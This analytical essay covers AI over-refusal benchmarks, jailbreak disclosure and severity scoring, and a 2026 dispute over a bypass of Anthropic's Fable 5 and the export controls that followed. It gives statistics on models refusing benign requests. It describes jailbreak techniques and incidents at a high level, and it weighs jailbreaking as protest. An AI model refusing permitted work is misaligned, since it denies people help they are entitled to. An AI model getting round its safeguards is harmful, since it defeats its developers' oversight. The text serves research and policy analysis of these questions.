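The researchers selected prompts that models refuse, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fixed set of models on several benchmarks. On average, the models refused 40% of prompts in FalseReject, 12% in XSTest (an older, handwritten set), and 6% in OR-Bench (a much larger, AI-generated set). An advocate could therefore choose a benchmark that makes over-refusal by the same models look widespread or nearly solved.

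Yuan and colleagues tested models on both harmless and harmful prompts, so their results show wrongful refusals as well as wrongful answers. Their single-turn benchmark has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, some of which are minimal edits of safe prompts, such as replacing the Christmas lights with a person. Human raters found that DeepSeek-R1 at least partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. The paper gives both 27.4% and 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, and its figures for individual prompt types fit the lower number. Qwen2-VL also refused the most unsafe prompts, about 91%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84% for Llama-3.3. One would expect this pattern if the models differed mainly in how cautious they were, though the study tested only four models.

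The multi-turn version is harder to interpret. It has 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a magical world, each with 20 prompts that the researchers consider safe in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% to 27%. But after the first turn, the models saw only the new prompt and up to four of their own previous answers, so they could learn about the scenario only from those answers, if at all. Many of the prompts would also be unsafe outside their scenario, and anyone can claim to be a novelist or a language student, so a developer would regard some of the refusals that the benchmark counts as over-refusal as resistance to a jailbreak.

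*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison in biology. It contains three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In May 2026, the study ran each of the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. The last column below shows Youden's J, calculated here as the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate.

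| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

A model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of how well the model tells the versions apart. Kimi refuses nearly everything, and Gemini refuses little in either column. Youden's J also has a weakness, because it gives both error rates the same weight. The two filters in the invented example score almost the same, 0.94 and 0.945, although one blocks ten times as many harmless requests as the other. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them is not obviously right.

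The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 looks bad however one weighs wrongful refusals against harmful answers. The newer model refused 23 prompts that the older one had mostly answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt moved the other way. Weidener and colleagues conclude that Anthropic increased over-refusal without detecting more harmful requests. That conclusion is a little hasty, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement. Anthropic may also have wanted more resistance to jailbreaks, which straightforward prompts do not test.

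The study's AI judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a filter with a few stock responses rather than a model weighing each case. If so, many of the false positives probably result from a boundary Anthropic set deliberately, and the company would not need a jailbreak to learn about them.

### The Gemini complaints of August 2026

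It is hard to establish from outside that a filter has become stricter, as the recent case of Google's Gemini shows. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the unsigned blog The AI Downside, claims that an update to the Gemini app around 26 August tightened the filters without announcement. Users then complained on Google's support forum that the app blocked fiction mentioning blood and, in one case, a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

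The post is weak evidence. It relies on forum complaints and on ratings from MWM, an app-tracking firm. It also gives two dates for one user's report, 9 August and 9 September, and the second is a day after the post was published.

The fall in the rating is also weak evidence. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* describes an almost identical drop on iPhones in June, from 3.66 to 2.87 stars, and attributes it to invented answers, missing image tools and a layout bug.

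Similar complaints were circulating before the update. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (2026), published on 6 August, collected complaints from social media, mostly about forgotten context, endless loops and ignored instructions. Some users thought Google had sharply tightened its safety systems, causing answers to stop mid-sentence. Google had not responded when the article came out.

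The thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* on Google's developer forum concerns a different product, a tool for building with Gemini. It had 322 replies and about 22,000 views by 20 November, according to a list of related threads below a post by the user Balinor. Another thread on the list, about safety controls that do not seem to work, was last active in May.

Over-refusal does not seem to have been a leading complaint about Gemini in July. Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the app, asked users on X what it still did badly and read more than 1,700 replies. His top ten problems began with unreliable connections to Google's office software, followed by inconsistent use of tools, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still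 gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) mentions a complaint about the guardrails on celebrity likenesses, which Google declined to change. However, Woodward chose the ten himself, and a list from July would not show whether anything changed in August.

There is better evidence that Google's filters sometimes react to words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that Google Photos, which uses Gemini for some searches, blocked searches for "cannabis" and similar terms even where the drug is legal. Techzine reported that an earlier Gemini update made an app for abuse survivors unusable because the model began treating their experiences as too explicit.

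Gemini therefore quite likely refused some harmless prompts in August 2026, but nobody has shown that it refused more of them after the update than before. Showing that would require running the same prompts through the app before and after the update, and users who noticed a difference only afterwards could no longer test the earlier version.

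## What a successful jailbreak shows about a rule

A jailbreak shows that a developer's safeguards can fail. It does not show whether the rule behind them is a good one, because a screenshot of a forbidden answer fits at least three diagnoses:

- The rule is overbroad. It forbids something harmless, as OpenAI's rule on erotica arguably did in the case of the explicit story about two people on a train.
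- The rule is sound, but the model or filter misapplied it to a harmless request. The refusal to give the Toronto mayor's office number was a mistake of this kind.
- The rule is sound, but its enforcement failed. Someone who gets a precise methamphetamine recipe out of a chatbot has found such a failure.

After a successful jailbreak, a developer should rewrite the rule if it is too broad, retrain the model if it misapplies a sound rule, and patch the enforcement if that is what failed. If the rule is too broad and the developer only patches the bypass, the rule becomes harder to escape and users are worse off than before.

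Strictly speaking, getting around a misapplied rule is circumvention, not a jailbreak, because nobody meant the safeguards to stop that request. People post such cases as jailbreaks anyway because they usually can't tell from a refusal what went wrong. The same wording may also get a model to produce both a harmless sex scene and a methamphetamine recipe, in which case the developer has reason to loosen a rule and to fix a weakness in the safeguards.

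### Sound rules break too

A successful jailbreak doesn't show that a rule is bad, because good rules can be broken too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that this weakness is inherent in machine learning. A model learns from examples roughly where the line between allowed and forbidden requests runs, and the approximation always leaves gaps. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, has proved a similar result, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

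Universal jailbreaks show most clearly that getting past a rule doesn't reveal whether it was too strict, because they work against almost all of a model's rules. According to CNAS, the early "Do Anything Now" prompt worked on questions about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual content. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours.

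### A worked example

A successful jailbreak proves little about whether a rule is overbroad. Suppose a developer has 1,000 rules, of which 200 (20%) are overbroad, and jailbreakers attack all of them. They succeed against 80% of the overbroad rules and 70% of the others, perhaps because the developer guards harmless material a little less carefully. Of the 720 rules they break, 160 (22%) are overbroad, which is only slightly more than the 20% among all the rules.

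They therefore break 160 overbroad rules and 560 others, so about 22% of the 720 broken rules are overbroad. Someone who thought a particular rule had a 20% chance of being overbroad should raise that to about 22% on learning that a jailbreak has broken it.

Now suppose experts look at what people were asking for when they broke each rule. They judge the requests harmless for 90% of the overbroad rules and 20% of the others. That leaves 144 overbroad rules and 112 others, so a rule in this group has a 144 in 256 chance of being overbroad, or about 56%.

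The same calculation is shorter with odds. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by how much likelier each piece of evidence is if the rule is overbroad than if it isn't:

1/4 × (80/70) × (90/20) = 9/7, or about 56%

The jailbreak multiplies the odds by about 1.14, and the expert finding multiplies them by 4.5. The expert finding alone would have raised the probability from 20% to 53%. Nearly all the information comes from the request, which the experts could have examined without a jailbreak.

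A jailbreak alone would raise the probability that a rule is overbroad from 20% to 50% only if success were four times as likely against an overbroad rule as against any other, say 80% compared with 20%. That ratio could be realistic for a model like Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of it that reach only the safety margin, and few that reach seriously harmful material. A success against such a model may be decent evidence that the unlocked material was harmless, though Anthropic would already expect that.

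The example also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the rule is overbroad. Even 56% is not very high, and much of the remaining 44% is probably sound rules that the model misapplied, because experts would call those requests harmless too. To tell an overbroad rule from a misapplied one, someone has to read the rule and check whether it forbids the request. This is easy when the developer has published the rule in enough detail, and close to impossible when the only evidence is a blocked message.

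### One bypass and three readings of it

A real bypass of Fable 5 produced this disagreement. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government treated the bypass as a dangerous failure of enforcement and imposed export controls in response. CNAS reports that officials described the bypass as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner".

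Anthropic called it a borderline case. In its view, the researchers had gotten the model to do routine defensive work that the filters block only as a precaution. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

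Anthropic privately sent the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, the security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She denied that there had been a bypass, telling The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers' requests were defensive, and that a model cannot lose the ability to answer them without becoming worse at repairing software.

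Moussouris's review is about the closest thing on the public record to the expert finding in the example. She looked at what the researchers had asked for and what they got, and gave reasons. But she was one reviewer, Anthropic chose her (though she says it did not pay her), and she had spent years arguing that export controls on security tools hurt defenders. A sceptic might think a finding from her only twice as likely if the rule was overbroad as if it was not, instead of 4.5 times as likely. With the example's invented numbers, that would raise the probability that the rule was overbroad from 22% to 36%.

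Moussouris and Anthropic largely agreed that the requests were harmless. They disagreed about whether a developer should block harmless requests as a precaution, and no further jailbreak could settle that. Anthropic responded to the bypass with a tighter filter. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the fix had slowed defenders, as she had warned.

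### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute also prompted Anthropic to publish a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to grade jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a level.

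| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up even experts | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works in a try or two and takes little skill with AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
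| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Assessors score capability gain first, and if a jailbreak scores zero there, they stop and record CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the model has found a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale: a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack that any common tutorial explains rates CJS-0.

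Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak rates CJS-0, even though the output is the same, because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

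If someone thinks a block is no longer justified because weaker public models can do the same task, they can run the task on one of those models and publish the result. That would be better evidence than a jailbreak, and it does not require bypassing any safeguards.

The discoverability axis is awkward for anyone who publishes jailbreaks as a protest. A technique gets the full score on that axis if it is posted publicly, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. More people can exploit a public security flaw, so the scoring makes sense for security, but it also means that the publicity a protest needs makes a patch more urgent. The exception is a jailbreak with no capability gain, which stays at CJS-0 however many people read about it.

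CNAS proposes different criteria for US government agencies to use: how universal the jailbreak is, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous work, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain it. Like Anthropic's scale, these criteria would help a developer decide how fast to patch, but a decision about the rule also depends on how much the block hinders honest users.

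### Does "no capability gain" mean the block was pointless?

A CJS-0 rating looks like a strong argument against a block. If an attacker can get the same help from an ordinary scanner, the block protects nobody and still gets in the way of honest users. Anthropic already reasons this way about finding vulnerabilities.

The argument works less well outside cybersecurity. Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, but many rules exist to protect someone from the output itself. The Reddit user who wanted a stranger's photograph altered could presumably have used other software, so the capability gain was close to zero, but the woman in the photograph still had good reason to want the request refused. A rule against sexual role-play with children still has a purpose even if a less restrictive chatbot allows it. Copyright is a milder case. 0DIN, which collects and scores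 jailbreak reports, included the reproduction of Harry Potter text in its original scoring system. Anyone can buy the books, so reproducing them adds no dangerous capability, but the author may still object. Anthropic, however, proposes its scale only for cybersecurity.

Small gains can also add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jailbreak saves each of 500 criminals one hour a week. An assessor might reasonably score the gain to each criminal as negligible, but together they gain 500 hours a week, about as much as a dozen extra criminals working full time. Anthropic's scale could account for some of this, since Mitchell notes that a material saving of time or expertise counts as a gain, but someone still has to judge which savings are material.

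The comparison with other models creates a related problem. If three companies offer equally capable models, each can correctly say that its own block is pointless because the other two would answer, even though all three blocks together might have stopped many attackers. Once one company loosens its rule, the others have a stronger argument for doing the same.

Who does the scoring also matters. Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will have a credibility problem, as would software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities. (The newsletter's author also has a stake, since he helped found a rival scoring project and suggests it as a home for the work.) While contesting the export controls, Anthropic announced that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it was either benign or too minor to add anything specific to its strongest model. Its later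 tests support this, but a company that wants its product back on sale has a reason to find no gain. A company defending an unpopular filter would have the opposite incentive. The rule that assessors can't lower a score does not remove either bias, because the company also chooses which scores go into the total.

For nearly two decades, the software industry has graded security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random, since the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what it would expose. Judging a jailbreak by its technique alone has the same problem, because the same technique may be trivial against a customer-service chatbot but serious against an agent with access to a company's live systems.

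A finding that a jailbreak gives attackers no gain is a good reason to review a rule whose only purpose is to keep a capability from them, but it is little help in judging rules with other purposes. A large gain does not show that a rule is right, because a model that finds flaws no other tool can find is also unusually valuable to the people who fix them.

### Exit, voice and user audits

A jailbreak might be a legitimate way of objecting to a rule even if it is weak evidence about the rule. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice.

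A user who quietly jailbreaks a model keeps paying for it and gets what the rule denies her, so the developer loses no revenue and receives no complaint. Hirschman worried that complaints could weaken when customers can easily leave, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. He thought this had happened to Nigeria's railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for better trains. Jailbreaking may have a similar effect, because the users most able to explain what is wrong with a filter are often the ones who can get round it, and they then have less reason to write to the developer.

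A public jailbreak with a stated complaint is closer to what Hirschman called voice. But he was writing mainly about decline, where unhappy customers are a sign that something has gone wrong. Some refusal rules deny customers what they want in order to protect other people. A developer that treated every complaint as a sign of poor quality would give the man with the stranger's photograph what he asked for.

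User-led auditing is a more promising comparison. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), by Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues, describes how ordinary users notice that a system behaves harmfully and then test it together. In 2020, for example, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, and posted test images so that others could repeat the tests. Twitter ran its own analysis, found a small bias in that direction, and largely gave up automatic cropping.

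Like the Twitter users, jailbreakers test a system in public and compare results. But the Twitter users found their evidence by using the site normally, without having to bypass any safeguards. The equivalent evidence that a rule is overbroad is a harmless request and the refusal it received, which anyone can check by sending the same request.

A jailbreak can supply such an audit with the answer that the model withheld, which is useful when people disagree about what that answer would contain. A novelist can show that the refused scene was tame, and Moussouris could judge the Fable 5 bypass partly because the researchers had recorded what the model produced. For most over-refusals, such as a refusal to give the mayor's office number, the request alone is enough to show that the answer would be harmless.

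### Civil disobedience

People who break a rule openly because they think it is wrong may see themselves as practising civil disobedience. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines this as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing the law or policy. It appeals to principles of justice that the community shares. Those who practise it give fair notice and accept the legal consequences. Rawls thinks they have to "pay a certain price to convince others" that they are sincere. They should normally have tried ordinary appeals first.

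Few jailbreakers meet all these conditions. The Discord users who asked others to keep prompts off public platforms were hiding what they did. If they objected on principle, Rawls would call their conduct conscientious evasion, his term for secretly breaking a law that one believes to be wrong. Pliny the Liberator acts publicly but objects to filters in general, and so seems closer to what Rawls calls a militant, who rejects the system as a whole instead of appealing to principles already accepted within it. The usual penalty, a ban, is also small for someone who posts under a pseudonym and can open another account.

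Later philosophers have relaxed these demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes the objection that advance notice lets the authorities prevent the protest. A developer warned of a jailbreak could likewise prevent it with a patch. Some philosophers also accept secret acts if the person takes responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about US surveillance. Two scholars count attacks on websites by the hacker collective Anonymous as civil disobedience, although the participants acted partly for fun. By these looser standards, a jailbreaker who also enjoys herself might still qualify if she signs her name, identifies the rule and explains why it is wrong.

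A protester who publishes jailbreaks would still have to choose carefully what to unlock. Rawls allows protesters to break a different law from the one they oppose, but remarks that nobody should commit treason to object to a harsh treason law. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks a chemistry filter is too strict should not publish instructions for a nerve agent, but could publish a harmless answer that the filter blocks. A universal jailbreak is much harder to defend because it bypasses the sound rules along with the bad one. Unlike a lunch-counter sit-in, it can also help strangers do harm after the protest, until the developer patches it.

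A deeper problem with the comparison is that a developer is not a government. Breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily breaking the law, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another model. Rawls also reserves civil disobedience mainly for clear and serious injustice, such as denying a minority the vote. He would normally leave tax policy to the ordinary political process, because reasonable people disagree about it and judging it takes a lot of statistical and other information. A safety filter's threshold looks much more like tax policy than like the right to vote. But Rawls assumed a democracy, where people can vote against a tax they dislike, and chatbot users have no vote on the filters.

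## What developers do after a jailbreak becomes public

Developers usually try to stop a published jailbreak from working, whatever the people who published it intended. The June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented because Anthropic published a dated account of its response. It is also atypical because the key report came from Amazon and the US government intervened within days.

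### From a report to a patch

The company first has to learn of the jailbreak, which may happen through a public post, a report from a tester or business partner, or something strange in the logs. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can research jailbreaks, and concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this has real drawbacks with customers. It has also promised a team to watch the main reporting channels round the clock.

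Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak and, if it works, grade its severity. Anthropic plans to use its draft scale for this. In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it intends to start applying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Developers can fix a jailbreak in the model itself or in a separate classifier. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can retrain a classifier much more often. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order.

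Before deploying a fix, the developer checks that it stops the technique. A careful developer also checks how many harmless requests the fix blocks. Outsiders sometimes test the fix too. For Fable 5, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work at the safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. They think the bigger problem is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one to the company.

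Known jailbreaks seem to stop working over time. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. Eleven is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The counts also can't separate the effect of patches from that of Fable 5's wide safety margin, since even an unpatched model would score zero if it refused everything.

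Nobody in this sequence has to ask whether the rule was a good one. Staff could most naturally ask this when they reproduce the jailbreak, because they then have the request and the answer in front of them. If the answer is harmless, they could say so and pass the case to whoever writes the rules.

### Keeping a detector up to date

A classifier that detects current jailbreaks gets worse as people invent new ones. To measure how fast, Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones covering February to December 2023. The ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

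Most of the jailbreak traffic is simulated. The researchers recovered 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, the voting site that Alex Albert ran, and found 76 distinct jailbreaks that met their criteria. For each day they drew ten at random, using one model for novices, who picked jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes, and another for experienced users, who favoured those gaining votes fastest. This produced about 3,000 prompts. Another 900 came from posts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, which the researchers checked for general-purpose jailbreaks, partly by hand. Almost none of the jailbreaks came with a request, so the researchers added a different harmful request to each.

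They then trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector weekly prevented most of these misses. With each detector's threshold set so that 0.1% of ordinary prompts triggered it, the one trained once caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the one retrained weekly caught 99.7%.

The detector could also supply its own training labels. Each week it classified the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it as if those classifications were correct. This worked as well as retraining on the true labels, which in practice would mean paying people to label every prompt. But the method depends on jailbreaks changing slowly and on having enough labelled data at the start. With only one initial week of labelled data, the self-trained detector could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1%.

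It also did poorly on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the data, catching only 14% and 10% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. The researchers built a second system that checks whether a suspicious wording also unlocks other forbidden requests. This system caught 79% and 51%, but it had ten times as many false positives on ordinary prompts, so they suggest using it mainly to flag new jailbreaks for human analysts.

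The study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. This is doubtful for communities whose members spend much of their time discussing which prompts still work. The data end in 2023 and exclude jailbreaks that unfold over several messages.

### Whether patches block more harmless requests

In this study, weekly retraining improved detection without blocking more harmless requests. In the invented example of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, a stricter threshold caught 40 more harmful requests but also blocked 44,955 more harmless ones. If the harmful requests were all jailbreaks and the detectors performed as they did for Piet and colleagues, weekly retraining would catch 39 more (997 instead of 958). The detector would block about 999 harmless requests with or without retraining.

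This is encouraging but limited evidence about over-refusal. The researchers tested false positives on everyday chatbot traffic, which probably contains few of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions that models tend to refuse. They also classified prompts as attacks by their jailbreak wording, not by the request inside, so blocking a request for a rude limerick counts as a success if the user made it with a famous jailbreak.

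When cleaning the data, the researchers removed 1,036 prompts from the website FlowGPT because each worked for only one purpose. Many prompts of this type were long role-playing stories meant to draw out explicit content. Removing them was reasonable for a study of general-purpose jailbreaks, but a developer would learn the most from these prompts about demand for sexual fiction, and so about whether its rule on the subject is too strict. A company that collected jailbreaks only to train detectors could easily discard the same evidence.

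Other evidence suggests that patches can increase over-refusal. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused students more often when the students said they were authorised, and suspected that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks. If so, a patch probably causes more over-refusal when honest people write things that resemble the jailbreak. The general-purpose jailbreaks of 2023 were mostly long, peculiar instructions that nobody with an ordinary question would type, so a detector could learn to recognise them while blocking few other requests. Honest professionals, however, routinely say they are authorised. The Fable 5 bypass was even harder to distinguish from normal use.

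### Fable 5's launch and Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

A week before this release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking leading AI companies to share their most advanced models for a cybersecurity review. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources said officials had told Anthropic its launch would be the first test of the order.

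Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been "liberated" shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim, saying that some of the answers in the screenshots had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information available in public sources. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined in conversation, which Anthropic called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst misuse run separately from the model, and the company said a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

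Anthropic's reply depends partly on a narrow definition of "jailbreak". The spokesperson said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But Anthropic also lists training the model to decline among its defences, so persuading the model not to decline defeats a safeguard, though a weak one. Pliny may have found a real but minor jailbreak and greatly exaggerated its importance.

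The post does not seem to have changed the filters. When Anthropic explained its new classifier at the end of June, it attributed the change to Amazon's findings and did not mention Pliny.

### The Amazon report

The decisive report came from Amazon, not from a public jailbreak community. Its researchers found their bypass within days of the launch, and the findings reached the government through the company's leadership. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a source who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Amazon would not discuss the details, saying only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

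Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and belongs to Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners Mythos 5 for defensive work. It had far better access to government than an anonymous Reddit user would, and no obvious reason to protest against refusals.

0DIN instead names Pliny's viral post as the immediate cause of the order. This is probably wrong. Administration officials told FOX Business that their concerns came from the Amazon findings, and Anthropic gave the same explanation, although the two sides agreed on little else. Pliny's post may have made officials more nervous, but there is no good evidence that it did.

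### The order of 12 June

By Friday 12 June, officials and Anthropic were talking by phone, and their accounts of the calls conflict. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

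Amodei spoke to several senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to a Politico report that Bracy summarises in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. He did not persuade them. One White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate.

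The directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon as an "is-informed letter", which tells a specific company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the step unprecedented. Cyber Security News reports that the letter relied partly on a regulation about the risk of a product reaching a foreign military-intelligence user.

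The order's wording still allowed Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so three days after the launch it suspended both Fable 5 and the other model for everyone. Anthropic considered the bypass that led to the order trivial.

### Two views of the risk

Anthropic protested the same day. It said the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to have the model read one codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a weakness like this would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

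In the company's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, which supports its view of how much the bypass unlocked. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's paper, went further, describing the work as "Defense Oriented Prompting" that gave defenders capabilities they need (quoted in Ma, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026). Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic would not quite agree, since it says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

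Officials saw a national security risk. They told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyberattack abilities. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible worry that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass, but notes that this rests on anonymous sources. Outside government, the security expert Bruce Schneier also stated that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

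Anthropic has better evidence than officials do about what the bypass produced. It named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Officials have not given an example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models can't, which they would need to support their stronger claim. Anthropic's results call for some caution because it was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale, but Moussouris had reached a similar conclusion from the paper.

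The government's position is more reasonable if it was worried about what might come next. If testers got past the safeguards within three days, somebody else might soon get further, and Anthropic itself described the model behind them as the most capable of its kind. Officials also cared a lot about how quickly the company responded. That would justify demanding a fast investigation. It less clearly justified the order, which puzzled even some supporters of export controls because it shut out allies as well as adversaries.

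### The return and the new filter

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and fix them without waiting to be asked, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models.

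Anthropic had also worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, apparently including the old ones. That view is somewhat at odds with the Commerce Department's decision to pull the model while the old safeguards were in place.

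However, the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The bypass asked the model to read code and fix it, which programmers do constantly, so a filter that blocks it will tend to block ordinary requests too. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was, so outsiders cannot work out how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for each one it was meant to catch. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and variations on it might get past the classifier more often.

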